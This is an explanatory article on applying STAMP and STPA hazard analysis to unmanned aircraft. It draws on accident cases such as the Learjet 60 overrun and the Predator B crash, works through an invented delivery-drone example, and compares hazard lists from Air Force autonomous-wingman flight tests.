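# Applying STAMP and STPA to unmanned and autonomous aircraft

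## What STAMP and STPA are, and which aircraft they are applied to

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set it out in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers use it, preferably before the system is built, to work out how the system could cause harm and which requirements would prevent that.

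STAMP is a set of assumptions about why accidents occur, not a procedure (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA is one of several tools based on those assumptions, as is CAST, which is used to investigate accidents. Engineers have used STPA on cars, chemical plants, medical devices and missile defence, and Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* lists unmanned aircraft among the applications. STPA studies of unmanned aircraft usually cover the whole unmanned aircraft system (UAS), which consists of the aircraft, its ground station, radio links and remote crew.

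### The Learjet 60 at Columbia

On 19 September 2008 a Learjet 60 business jet ran off the end of a runway at Columbia, South Carolina. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the accident almost second by second.

The tyres were underinflated by about 36 percent. The first one burst less than two seconds after the first officer called V1, the speed beyond which a crew should continue the take-off unless they seriously doubt that they can control the aircraft. The captain hesitated, then rejected the take-off and raised the levers for reverse thrust. This opened the thrust reversers, doors behind each engine that redirect the exhaust forwards, and the aircraft began to slow. But fragments of tyre had damaged equipment around the landing gear,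 including the circuit for the squat switches, which sense whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight. Their signal changed from "ground" to "air".

Learjet's engineers had provided for an "air" signal. Because a reverser that opens in flight can make an aircraft uncontrollable, they had designed the system to close the reversers when almost any of the conditions for reverse thrust ceased to hold. The reversers closed, but the cockpit levers stayed at full reverse, where the captain had put them. The forward and reverse levers share one linkage and one sensor for lever angle. The engine computers had now switched to the forward-thrust schedule, so the full-reverse lever angle produced forward thrust close to take-off power. The aircraft was then doing about 123 knots with some 2,500 feet of runway left, and it accelerated for several seconds before the crew reacted.

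Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Primer and Mini-Tutorial*, comments that the control system in this accident operated exactly as designed. That is true of the control logic but not of the aircraft as a whole, since tyres had burst and a circuit had been lost. The NTSB named the operator's tyre maintenance and the captain's late decision to stop as the probable cause, and the reverser design as a contributing factor.

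Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which nothing broke, involving a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate and the thrust reversers did not open. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open as usual, called for high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The accident illustrates STAMP's central claim that a combination of parts can be lethal even when every part meets its specification.

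### The basic control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, which is the information about the process and its surroundings that the controller treats as true, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose control actions.

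In the Learjet, the electronics governing the engines and reversers were one such controller. The controlled process was the engines, the reverser doors and, through them, the aircraft's motion along the runway. Feedback came from the squat switches and other sensors. The critical item in the process model was whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. The control algorithm contained the rule "if in the air, close the reversers and use the forward schedule", and the control actions were the command to close the reversers and the new thrust setting. At Columbia, wrong feedback made the process model wrong, so a rule that made sense in flight produced a dangerous command on the runway.

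The captain was also a controller, and her control loop worked no better. In a letter written during the investigation, the NTSB (2009) pointed out that her only lasting cue was that the "reversers deployed" lights had gone out. To cut the forward thrust, she had to push the reverse levers down to their stowed position, which a pilot trying to stop would be very unlikely to think of. The NTSB asked for levers whose position matched that of the reversers, and for better visual or aural cues. Both changes would improve the feedback to the crew without making any component more reliable.

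*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions that a controller needs to do its job, taken from the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby: it must have a suitable goal, be able to affect the process, be able to ascertain the state of the process, and have a model of the process. The captain had the right goal but had lost the other three, at least during the critical seconds.

In STAMP, safety means enforcing constraints on behaviour. One such constraint is that the engines must not produce forward thrust while the crew is commanding the aircraft to stop. Redundant parts and stronger materials can help enforce these constraints, as can software logic, procedures, training and regulation.

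### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, and analysts name the hazards, states of the whole system that lead to those losses in the worst conditions.
2. **Model the control structure.** Analysts draw the controllers, their control actions, the processes they control and the feedback they receive.
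3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, analysts ask in what context giving it, withholding it or getting its timing or duration wrong would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not take effect.

Some papers divide much the same content into a different number of steps. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), for example, has three steps, because it includes drawing the control structure in the first.

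Each result refers to an earlier one, so a reader can trace a requirement back through an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss. Analysts can begin when a design is little more than a sketch and add detail as the design develops. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), a case study on electric aircraft that take off vertically, an analysis of something as complex as helicopter operations yields up to a few thousand requirements, and engineers lack good frameworks for ranking them.

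### How STPA differs from methods that start from failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the components, the ways each can fail and the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst starts with an undesired event and works down, through AND and OR gates, to the failures that could combine to produce it. Given failure rates, the analyst can then calculate the event's probability. Both methods suit hardware that fails at random. Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail in that way, and that analysing parts separately misses the interactions between them. Their standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded, the movement made the leg sensors send a brief false touchdown signal, and the software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas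 notes that the sensors and the software both behaved as their designers had specified, so there was no component failure to find. An STPA analyst would ask when the command "shut down the engines" is dangerous, and then what could lead the computer to issue it. STPA does not give a probability for each hazard, which *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) lists as a limitation.

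The Learjet accident is weaker evidence against the older methods than its place in STPA teaching suggests. A squat switch circuit that wrongly signals "air" is a failure, and a competent fault tree for "forward thrust during braking" could include it. Learjet also had a warning in 2001, when another Learjet 60 struck deer just after landing at Troy, Alabama. The collision damaged the squat switch system, and the aircraft accelerated off the runway in the same way. Learjet then added the wheel-speed sensors to the reverser logic as a back-up, but they took effect only after the squat switches had signalled "air" for at least two minutes, so they did not help an aircraft that rejected its take-off before leaving the ground.

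The NTSB judged Learjet's safety analysis inadequate and attributed part of the problem to certification rules that dated from an earlier model. The Learjet 45, which had to meet newer rules, moves the cockpit levers to the stowed position and brings the engines to idle if its reversers close unexpectedly. Better use of existing methods might therefore have been enough. STPA would have a more modest advantage in such a case. In its third step, analysts ask the same questions about every command in every relevant context, including rejected take-offs, so the analysis depends less on someone having thought of the right top event for a fault tree.

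### Remote pilots, written rules and learned agents

"Unmanned" means only that no pilot is on board. An analyst using STPA also needs to know who or what chooses the control actions.

A person at a ground station controls a remotely piloted aircraft, either by flying it by hand or by sending it a route. Thomas's diagram of the Predator B, a large surveillance drone, shows a pilot who selects manual or autonomous mode and sends waypoints to the aircraft, where an autopilot moves the control surfaces. Even this remotely piloted aircraft therefore has a machine controller between the pilot and the control surfaces.

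Under rule-based automation, software chooses control actions by following rules that engineers have written, such as holding an altitude, flying to the next waypoint, or returning to base if the radio has been silent for a set number of seconds. A reviewer can read such a rule and ask when it would be wrong. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found, since the Learjet's reverser logic was also easy to read.

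A learned agent is a controller whose behaviour is learned from data or simulated trials. It is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. The agent takes in observations, such as airspeed, attitude and the position of other aircraft, and outputs an action, such as a stick deflection or a target heading. This mapping from observations to actions is the agent's policy.

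Reinforcement learning is one common way to produce a policy. Engineers build a simulator and write a reward function, which gives a score at each moment: points for staying near the desired path, say, and a large penalty for hitting the ground. The network begins with more or less arbitrary parameters and flies badly. At each time step it receives an observation and outputs an action; the simulator then computes the next state and the reward. Over many simulated flights, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters so as to increase the expected total reward,

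J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over possible flights, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one large family of algorithms, the adjustment makes an action more probable in a given situation if it led to more reward than expected there, and less probable if it led to less. Engineers then usually freeze the parameters and install the network. In flight there is no reward and no further learning, only the function from observations to actions.

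Engineers choose the reward, the simulator and the network's inputs and outputs, but they don't write the policy. A reviewer could point to the Learjet's rule about the squat switch, but a trained network has thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule.

Real aircraft combine these arrangements. For example, a learned agent may choose the heading while conventional software moves the control surfaces and a remote pilot has the authority to take over. Classifying each control action is therefore more useful than classifying the aircraft as a whole.

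### What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

A remote pilot's commands travel by radio and can arrive late or not at all. If the link drops, the aircraft flies on with the instructions it already has. An onboard controller must then keep it clear of terrain and other traffic, and air traffic controllers need to know what it will do. In Ashby's terms, the remote pilot can affect the aircraft only while the link works.

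Removing the pilot from the cockpit also reduces feedback. A pilot on board hears the engine, feels vibration and looks out of the window. A remote pilot has only the sensor data that the link delivers, and a machine controller has only its sensors. Losing even one small cue can matter. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary.

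A ground station also introduces hazards that a cockpit does not have. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B was flying a night surveillance mission near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched control to the second console, normally used by the camera operator. Flying's *Pilot Tricks by Remote Control* explains that the same lever controls fuel flow when a console is in pilot mode and the camera's iris when it is in camera mode. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2007), the pilot was in a hurry and had not matched the lever positions on the two consoles. The second console's lever was in the fuel cut-off position, so the engine lost all power. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. A STAMP analyst would add that the lever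 began commanding fuel cut-off as soon as the second console took control, even though nobody had moved it.

NTSB (2007) reported that the aircraft came down in a sparsely populated residential area and that nobody on the ground was hurt. Nobody was on board, so the people at risk were those in the houses below and in any other aircraft nearby. Unless an unmanned aircraft carries passengers, its destruction is in itself only a loss of property. Steering it into an empty field can therefore be the safest option left, whereas a deliberate crash can seldom be treated as a safe control action when analyzing a crewed aircraft.

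## Setting the boundary and writing the losses and hazards

In the first step of STPA, stakeholders agree on what counts as a loss. Their decision determines whether flying a failing drone into an empty field is a safe action or an accident. Analysts also choose the system boundary in this step and turn each hazard into a constraint. Leveson and Thomas define the losses before the boundary. For an unmanned aircraft, it may be better to sketch the boundary first, because the analyst can then see which stakeholders need to agree on the losses.

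### Where the system ends

The analyst chooses the boundary, which need not follow the aircraft's skin or any other physical edge. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, people may die if radioactive material escapes while the wind is blowing towards a city. The engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the city's location, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment.

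A boundary around the aircraft alone is too narrow for almost any unmanned aircraft. At Nogales, the lever that cut off the Predator's fuel was in the ground station. An analyst who treated the ground station as part of the environment would have had little reason to ask what each lever commands after a change of console. Regulators also look beyond the airframe. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, gives a method for judging whether a particular drone operation can go ahead safely. *Anexo I Glosario de terminos* (2024) gives the SORA definition, under which an unmanned aircraft system is airworthy if the aircraft and all its associated elements are in a condition for safe operation.

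The radio link is harder to place. An operator chooses the radios and decides what the aircraft does when the link is lost, but cannot control interference and may rent capacity on a network that another company runs. The analyst can put the radio equipment, its settings and the aircraft's lost-link behaviour inside the boundary, and leave interference and network outages in the environment, assuming the worst case for both.

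For traffic management, where to set the boundary depends on who is doing the analysis. An aviation authority can redesign at least part of air traffic control, but a delivery company cannot. *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Urano's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a wide boundary. It derives constraints for bringing unmanned aircraft into the national airspace, which are meant to guide both regulation and technology.

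Organisations outside the boundary can still matter to the analysis. *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, 2017) defines its system as the drone, its remote controller and a display, but assigns some of its 70 safety requirements to the manufacturer and the aviation authority. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide for software teams, recommends documenting hazards that the designers cannot control, because someone else may have to manage the risk. It also warns that software alone rarely causes a loss, so an analysis confined to the software may miss the harm. For example, if a team drew its boundary around a drone's flight computer, its analysis could include a wrong motor command but not the people the drone would hurt as a result.

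### Which outcomes count as losses

Leveson and Thomas find the losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and restating each value as a loss. For example, an operator values a fleet of usable aircraft, so "loss of aircraft" goes on the list. A loss should not name a component or a cause, which rules out "brake failure". But it may depend on things the designers do not control, such as who is standing under the flight path.

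In *Hazard analysis of aircraft inspection by drone assistant system using STPA*, Khail (2025) analysed a quadcopter that helps pilots inspect an aircraft before flight. The stakeholders include the drone operator, the flight crew, the maintenance team, the airport, the airlines and air traffic management. The analysis has six losses: loss of the mission, of the drone, of operational performance, of life or health, and of compliance with regulations, and unacceptable damage to the aircraft under inspection.

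Not everyone would count damage to the drone as a loss. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, SORA covers fatal injuries to third parties on the ground or in the air, and damage to critical infrastructure. That list includes neither the drone nor its mission. Plioutsias and colleagues define an accident as injury or property damage resulting from the operation of a drone, but it is unclear whether this includes damage to the drone itself. For military applications, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, lists "loss of or unintended damage to assets/equipment". The word "unintended" seems to allow for a commander deliberately sacrificing a drone.

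It is usually better to count the aircraft among the losses, provided that the stakeholders rank it below human life. If they leave it out, a crash in an empty field doesn't count as a loss, and nobody derives a requirement to prevent one. Without the ranking, the designers have no stated reason to prefer wrecking the drone in a field to saving it by landing on a busy road. Leveson and Thomas add that analysts can also use the ranking of losses to rank the later results.

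The published studies disagree more sharply about how to treat mission failure. Plioutsias and colleagues exclude it unless degraded safety causes it. Leveson and Thomas include "UAV does not complete surveillance mission" among their example hazards and link it only to loss of mission. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, link an uncompleted mission to loss of life as well. They give no reason, but a patient may die if a drone fails to deliver emergency medical equipment. For example, Flight Safety Foundation describes a scenario, set around 2030, in which a drone carries a defibrillator to a medical emergency in a city park.

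If mission failure counts as a loss, caution can be a hazard, since a drone that stays on the ground in a gale has failed its mission. Leveson and Thomas accept this consequence. Their hazard list for a nuclear plant includes "reactor shut down", although shutting down is often the right response to the other hazards on the list. They link it only to lost power generation, so a reader can see which hazards should take priority. The main drawback of including mission failure is extra work, because analysts must also check how every command affects the mission. A team that needs only a safety argument for a regulator can reasonably leave mission failure out, as long as it records the exclusion and no life depends on the delivery.

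### Testing a candidate hazard

Leveson and Thomas apply three tests to a hazard. It must be a state or condition of the whole system, which rules out component failures and conditions in the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be a state the designers want to prevent.

Thomas's model hazard, "Aircraft violates minimum separation", passes all three tests. It describes the aircraft in relation to its surroundings, it leads to a collision if the other aircraft is converging, and nobody wants it. It is still a hazard when the two aircraft pass each other harmlessly. It also does not specify the cause, which could be a pilot's slip, a late instruction or a software flaw. A drone project must still specify the minimum distance as a figure.

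"GPS fails" is not a hazard, because it names a component failure. It may well cause a fatal accident, and analysts should find it when they look for causes in the fourth step. Listing it as a hazard draws attention to receivers and jamming, and away from the case in which GPS works correctly but the software compares the GPS altitude with a map that uses a different zero level. To correct the entry, the analyst replaces it with the state that the failure could produce, such as a drone being too close to a building.

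"Strong wind" is a condition in the environment that no designer can prevent. Leveson and Thomas's hazard list for cars includes a hazard that adapts well to this case, in which the vehicle exceeds the safe operating envelope for its environment. For a drone, this becomes "drone flies in wind too strong for it to hold its path", which the operator can prevent by deciding not to fly.

"Aircraft is airborne" fails as a hazard because the aircraft is meant to fly, even though the phrase describes the system and being airborne could lead to a loss in a bad enough environment. "Command link is lost" also fails, because it describes only one part of the system. The hazard concerns where the aircraft might go next, since an aircraft that can continue safely without the link may be in no danger.

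Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. Plioutsias and colleagues list three hazards, two of which begin with "unsafe separation". Those two apply only to controlled flight, and the third is uncontrolled flight over a congested area. Read literally, the list omits an uncontrolled drone near a helicopter over open country. The requirement that matches the third hazard, that the drone shall be controlled during flight, is broader and covers that case. This is a good argument for leaving the worst-case surroundings out of a hazard, because the definition of a hazard already assumes them.

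Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. For aircraft in general, their list, taken from real projects, has seven:

- too little separation from other aircraft in flight
- controlled flight into terrain
- loss of control
- loss of airframe integrity
- conditions in the aircraft that harm human health
- departure from the designated taxiway, runway or apron
- coming too close to other objects on the ground

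Controlled flight into terrain belongs on the list because the aircraft may be working perfectly when it happens, so a search for technical failures alone can miss it. The shorter military list combines other aircraft and terrain into "fixed or moving objects" and keeps loss of control and loss of airframe integrity. Weapons add further hazards, including a weapon that does not release or detonate when commanded, which leads only to mission loss. The hazard to health inside the aircraft usually does not apply when nobody is on board. Neither list mentions falling cargo, an important hazard for a delivery drone.

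### Links, constraints and sub-hazards

For each hazard, analysts list the losses it can lead to. They can easily leave some out by picturing a typical outcome instead of the worst one. Johnson and colleagues link a violation of a drone's structural integrity only to loss of or damage to equipment, yet a drone that breaks up over a road can kill someone. Khail links wrong or incomplete inspection results to loss of mission and of operational performance. But the inspection drone also locates ice on the aircraft. If its report misses ice, a pilot who relies on it could crash after take-off, which in the worst case would kill people and destroy the aircraft.

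The analyst derives a system-level constraint by inverting the hazard, so "airframe integrity is lost" becomes "airframe integrity must be maintained under worst-case conditions". Leveson and Thomas also write constraints that limit the damage once a hazard has occurred. For example, if aircraft violate minimum separation, the violation must be detected and a collision prevented. Neither kind of constraint should prescribe a solution, such as a particular collision avoidance system, because a better one may exist.

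Inverting a hazard to get a constraint is almost mechanical, but published analyses sometimes depart from it. For the hazard that the drone flies in unauthorised areas, the direct inversion is that the drone must stay inside the authorised areas. Khail instead gives the constraint that the system must ensure communication with the stakeholders and the environment. Communication may help, but a drone in perfect communication can still enter an unauthorised area. According to the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework glossary, system-level constraints are not meant to be verifiable requirements. Those requirements come from the later steps.

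Sub-hazards are optional and most useful on large projects. To find them, analysts ask what someone must control to prevent the hazard. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, Leveson and Thomas list deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten sub-hazards. One of them, acceleration that continues during a rejected take-off, closely resembles what happened to the Learjet at Columbia. Sub-hazards also lead to more specific constraints. One constraint requires deceleration to occur within a certain number of seconds of landing or a rejected take-off, and the engineers determine that number.

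### An illustrative case: a delivery drone

The following case is invented. A company delivers parcels across a town with a battery-powered drone that flies beyond the pilot's sight. Onboard autonomy follows the route and steers around obstacles. One remote pilot monitors the flight and can intervene.

The company puts the drone, its autonomy, the parcel, the ground station, the remote pilot, its own radio equipment and its dispatch procedures inside the boundary. The mobile network, satellite navigation signals, the traffic management service, other aircraft, the weather and the people below are outside. The stakeholders agree four losses, in order of priority:

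- L-1: death or injury of people
- L-2: damage to other aircraft or to property on the ground
- L-3: loss of or damage to the drone
- L-4: failure of the delivery

They exclude noise and privacy, and record that they have done so.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The drone comes closer than the minimum separation to another aircraft | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-1: The drone must keep at least the minimum separation from other aircraft |
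| H-2: The drone comes closer to people, structures or terrain than the limit for that phase of flight | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-2: The drone must respect the distance limit for each phase of flight |
| H-3: The drone is out of control in flight | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-3: The drone must remain under control from take-off to landing |
| H-4: The drone in flight has too little energy to reach a landing place clear of people | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-4: The drone in flight must always have enough energy to reach such a place |
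| H-5: The drone drops its parcel outside a clear delivery area, or drops a part of itself anywhere | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-5: The drone must release only the parcel, and only over a clear delivery area |
| H-6: The drone does not deliver the parcel intact, on time and to the right place | L-4 | SC-6: The drone must deliver the parcel intact, on time and to the right place |

A lost link does not by itself put the drone into H-3, since the autonomy still controls the flight path. A drone that flies steadily and precisely towards a crane is heading for H-2, not H-3. H-4 mentions energy rather than the battery because a headwind or a long detour can produce the same state with a healthy battery. H-4 is separate from H-3 because a drone that can no longer reach a landing place may remain fully controllable for several minutes. If the company began to carry defibrillators, it would have to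 add L-1 to the losses listed for H-6.

H-4 is worth refining, since the company can prevent it at several points in a flight:

- H-4.1: The drone takes off with less energy than the route, the wind and the reserve require. It must not take off without that amount.
- H-4.2: The drone flies on towards the customer past the last point from which it can reach a landing place. It must turn back or divert before that point.
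- H-4.3: The drone hovers over an occupied delivery area until it has used the energy it needs to leave. It must leave while it still has that energy.

The company also needs a constraint for when prevention fails. SC-7 reads: if the drone can no longer reach a landing place clear of people, it must come down where it endangers the fewest people, even if that destroys it [H-4]. Ranking L-1 above L-3 justifies the last clause.

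## Taking over a hazard list from an earlier project

The delivery company wrote its losses and hazards from scratch. Engineers who develop a successor to an existing aircraft, or repeat an earlier kind of flight test, can start from the previous team's list. This saves time and lets them draw on experience they may lack. But the previous team wrote its list for a particular aircraft, crew and mission, and some of its entries and omissions may make sense only in that context.

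Both effects are visible in a line of US Air Force research on autonomous wingmen, which records where its hazards came from. A wingman is an aircraft that flies in formation with a lead aircraft and follows the lead pilot's directions.

### From Have Raider to Have Leash

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) analyses a flight test at Edwards Air Force Base in which software flew the wingman. Montes calls it the wingman project. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as Have Raider, a test by the Air Force's Test Pilot School. The wingman was a crewed aircraft standing in for an unmanned one. One pilot on board engaged the software for each manoeuvre, and a safety pilot could override it. The software used conventional control theory, not a learned agent.

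Two later analyses covered manned-unmanned teaming, in which a piloted lead aircraft works with unmanned wingmen. Hobbs published the first with other co-authors in 2018, and Robertson expanded it in 2019 in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*. Both divided the mission into eight phases. The 2018 analysis did not specify the mission, while Robertson considered surveillance and air-to-air combat.

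The 2022 paper concerns a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly the wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, starting from some distance away. A separate function, run-time assurance, would monitor both aircraft and change any command that would bring them too close together or take the wingman out of its permitted area. The wingman would carry at least two people, including a safety pilot.

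Both Montes and the Have Leash team call losses "accidents", which is why the labels in the table begin with A.

| Subject | Have Raider (Montes) | Have Leash (Hobbs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | | |
| People | Death or injury of ground personnel; death or injury of flight personnel | A1: Death or injury of a person |
| Ground property | Damage to or destruction of ground assets | A2: Damage to ground property |
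| Aircraft | Damage to or destruction of flight assets | A3: Damage to or destruction of the aircraft |
| Airspace | Entry into prohibited airspace or range | A4: Consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| Mission | Loss or destruction of test data | A5: Failure to achieve mission goals |
| **Hazards** | | |
| Separation | Too close to other flying objects; beyond the limits for closing on terrain | H1: Aircraft violates minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain |
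| Control | Aircraft departs aerodynamically stable flight | H2: Aircraft loses control |
| Area | Aircraft exits the allowable testing area | H3: Aircraft exits allowable airspace |
| Manoeuvres | None | H4: Aircraft conducts an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, which harms the safety pilot or exceeds the structural limits of the aircraft or its components |
| Data | None | H5: Aircraft does not keep data until someone can offload it for analysis |
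| Operations | None | H6: Aircraft does not execute planned operations |

The two sets of losses are almost the same. The Have Leash team combined the two losses concerning people, widened lost data to mission failure, and changed the loss concerning airspace. Being in prohibited airspace is a state of the aircraft, so it is a hazard, and H3 covers it. The changed loss, A4, is the harm that may follow.

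### Where the six hazards came from

Hobbs and colleagues attribute H1, H2 and H3 jointly to Have Raider and the two teaming analyses. Have Raider alone could be the source of all three, since each has a counterpart in Montes's list. Without the attribution, the resemblance would be weak evidence of borrowing, because Leveson and Thomas's general list for aircraft also includes too little separation and loss of control, and two teams could easily arrive at those hazards independently.

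H1 is less precise than the similar entries in Montes's list. Montes defined separation from other flying objects by closure rate as well as distance, and defined the terrain hazard as a trajectory and energy state that could end in a collision with the ground if not corrected. H1 gives only a minimum separation. Closure rate matters in formation flying because two aircraft 1,000 feet apart will meet in 100 seconds if they are closing at 10 feet per second, but in five seconds at 200 feet per second. The Have Leash team notes in its explanation of run-time assurance that a wingman may be at the minimum distance and already closing too fast to avoid a collision, but someone who copied only H1 would miss this.

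H4 comes from the "do no harm" requirement for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and flies a recovery manoeuvre. The automatic recovery must not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. The Have Leash team turned this rule about one function into a hazard for the whole aircraft, so H4 applies to manoeuvres that the neural network chooses as well as to those that the run-time assurance imposes.

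This change also filled a gap, because Montes's four hazards do not include structural damage, although Leveson and Thomas's general list includes loss of airframe integrity. A team that adopted the Have Raider list unchanged would have had no hazard for a wingman that kept its distance, stayed under control and remained inside the test area but damaged its wings. Montes drew up the losses after meeting stakeholders at Edwards, but he called the hazards a notional list for demonstration. Another project that copies the entries can easily leave out that caveat.

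The Have Leash team describe H5 and H6 as new. They added them because collecting data is the purpose of a flight test and often of an operational unmanned aircraft. Montes had already listed lost test data as a loss, but he linked it only to hazards such as coming too close to another aircraft or leaving the test area. None of those hazards covers a recorder that overwrites its memory during an otherwise perfect flight, so an analyst working down from them would have no reason to look for that failure. H5 supplies the missing hazard. H6 is less helpful, because "does not execute planned operations" comes close to restating A5.

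Montes's links between hazards and losses also need checking before reuse. He links leaving the test area to entering prohibited airspace and losing data, but not to death or injury. But an aircraft that leaves the area may meet civilian traffic, and the Have Leash team mention the danger to private citizens when they explain A4. Montes also doesn't link departing stable flight to lost data, although the resulting crash could destroy the recorder.

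### Sorting inherited worries

Earlier projects also leave behind less organized material, such as lists of common failures and the things that experienced pilots worry about. The Have Leash team collected some of these in interviews with stakeholders and found it hard to tell which were hazards and which were causes of hazards. For each one, they asked, "could this cause something already on the hazard list?" If it could, they recorded it as one of 14 common cause scenarios, their term for sets of conditions, identified before the detailed analysis, that could lead to a hazard.

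| | Common cause scenario | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An aircraft is on a collision course with another | H1 |
| 2 | An aircraft does not detect another on a collision course | H1 |
| 3 | The wingman manoeuvres in a way the lead does not expect | H1, H3, H4 |
| 4 | The wingman forces the lead's trajectory | H1, H2, H3, H4, H6 |
| 5 | An aircraft flies through another's jet wash | H2 |
| 6 | Environmental conditions, such as icing, are outside safe ranges | H2 |
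| 7 | GPS drops out | H1, H3, H6 |
| 8 | Communication or data drops out | H1, H3, H5, H6 |
| 9 | Communication is lost or degraded | H1, H3, H5, H6 |
| 10 | An aircraft loses sensing | H1, H3, H6 |
| 11 | An aircraft departs from its flight plan or contingency plan | H1, H3, H6 |
| 12 | A pilot is impaired, for example by distraction, overload, disorientation or loss of consciousness under high acceleration | H1, H2, H3, H4, H6 |
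| 13 | A malicious actor gains control of an aircraft | H1 to H6 |
| 14 | A malicious actor gains access to data | H6 |

The filter keeps the hazard list short without discarding what people know. For example, a GPS dropout is not a hazard, but the analysts keep it as scenario 7, linked to the hazards it could cause, so they can use it when they look for causes. The scenarios do not need to be tidy at this stage, so the overlap between 8 and 9 is fine.

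The filter's weakness is that a "no" may mean the hazard list is incomplete. Scenario 14 is linked only to H6, but an intruder can copy data from an aircraft that is executing its planned operations perfectly. The scenario probably causes none of the six hazards, and the list is probably missing one. The omission would be serious for a wingman in combat. Robertson warns that an enemy with access to imagery or communications could prepare a counterattack. After every "no", an analyst should therefore ask whether the scenario could lead to a loss in some other way. If it could, the hazard list needs a new entry. If the harm does not match any of the losses either, the analyst must go back to the stakeholders.

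### What carries over

Losses usually carry over well because they depend much more on what the stakeholders value than on the technology. Montes expected the list for the test wing at Edwards to change very rarely. The priority of each loss is less stable. The Have Leash team justify A3 by describing the test aircraft as one-of-a-kind national assets that would be extremely expensive to replace. An operator of cheap drones might keep the same loss but give it a much lower priority.

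Hazards that describe the aircraft's relationship to its surroundings also carry over if the new team supplies its own distances and limits. Montes thought hazards were rarely unique to one product, and recommended that a test organisation's safety managers keep a standard list for each project to select from. The safety office at Edwards already kept past hazard worksheets for reuse, but he observed that every team made small changes to them, so they rarely stayed consistent. A shorter list would be easier to keep standard, but any omission would be repeated in every project that used it, so the list would need a more careful review than Montes's demonstration list received.

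Montes derived 392 unsafe control actions from four hazards. Such actions are hard to reuse in another project because each depends on who can command what, and in which circumstances. Have Raider and Have Leash look similar, since both involve a wingman joining formation and a system for avoiding midair collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, however, the Have Raider system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the run-time assurance changes the commands, so it can turn the wingman at the wrong moment. An analyst who copied the Have Raider entries would miss this danger, because a system that only keeps a record cannot cause it.

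Operating assumptions are the easiest part to inherit by accident, because they often explain why a hazard is not on the list. The Have Leash team state their assumptions. The flights take place in daylight and good visibility, between a minimum and a maximum altitude that rule out collisions with terrain. No adversary is present. The lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre within known limits, and the only other traffic nearby is a photo aircraft at a safe distance. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes control. The team also expect the pilots or the ground crew to notice any unforeseen conditions.

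These assumptions are reasonable for a carefully managed test, but an operational wingman would violate several of them. The test analysis also covers only the period while the neural network and run-time assurance are active, and human pilots fly the aircraft to and from the test range. The list therefore has no hazard for leaving a runway or hitting something while taxiing, though both appear in Leveson and Thomas's general list. An unmanned wingman must take off and land, so its analysts would have to add these hazards.

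### Keeping an analysis alive across versions

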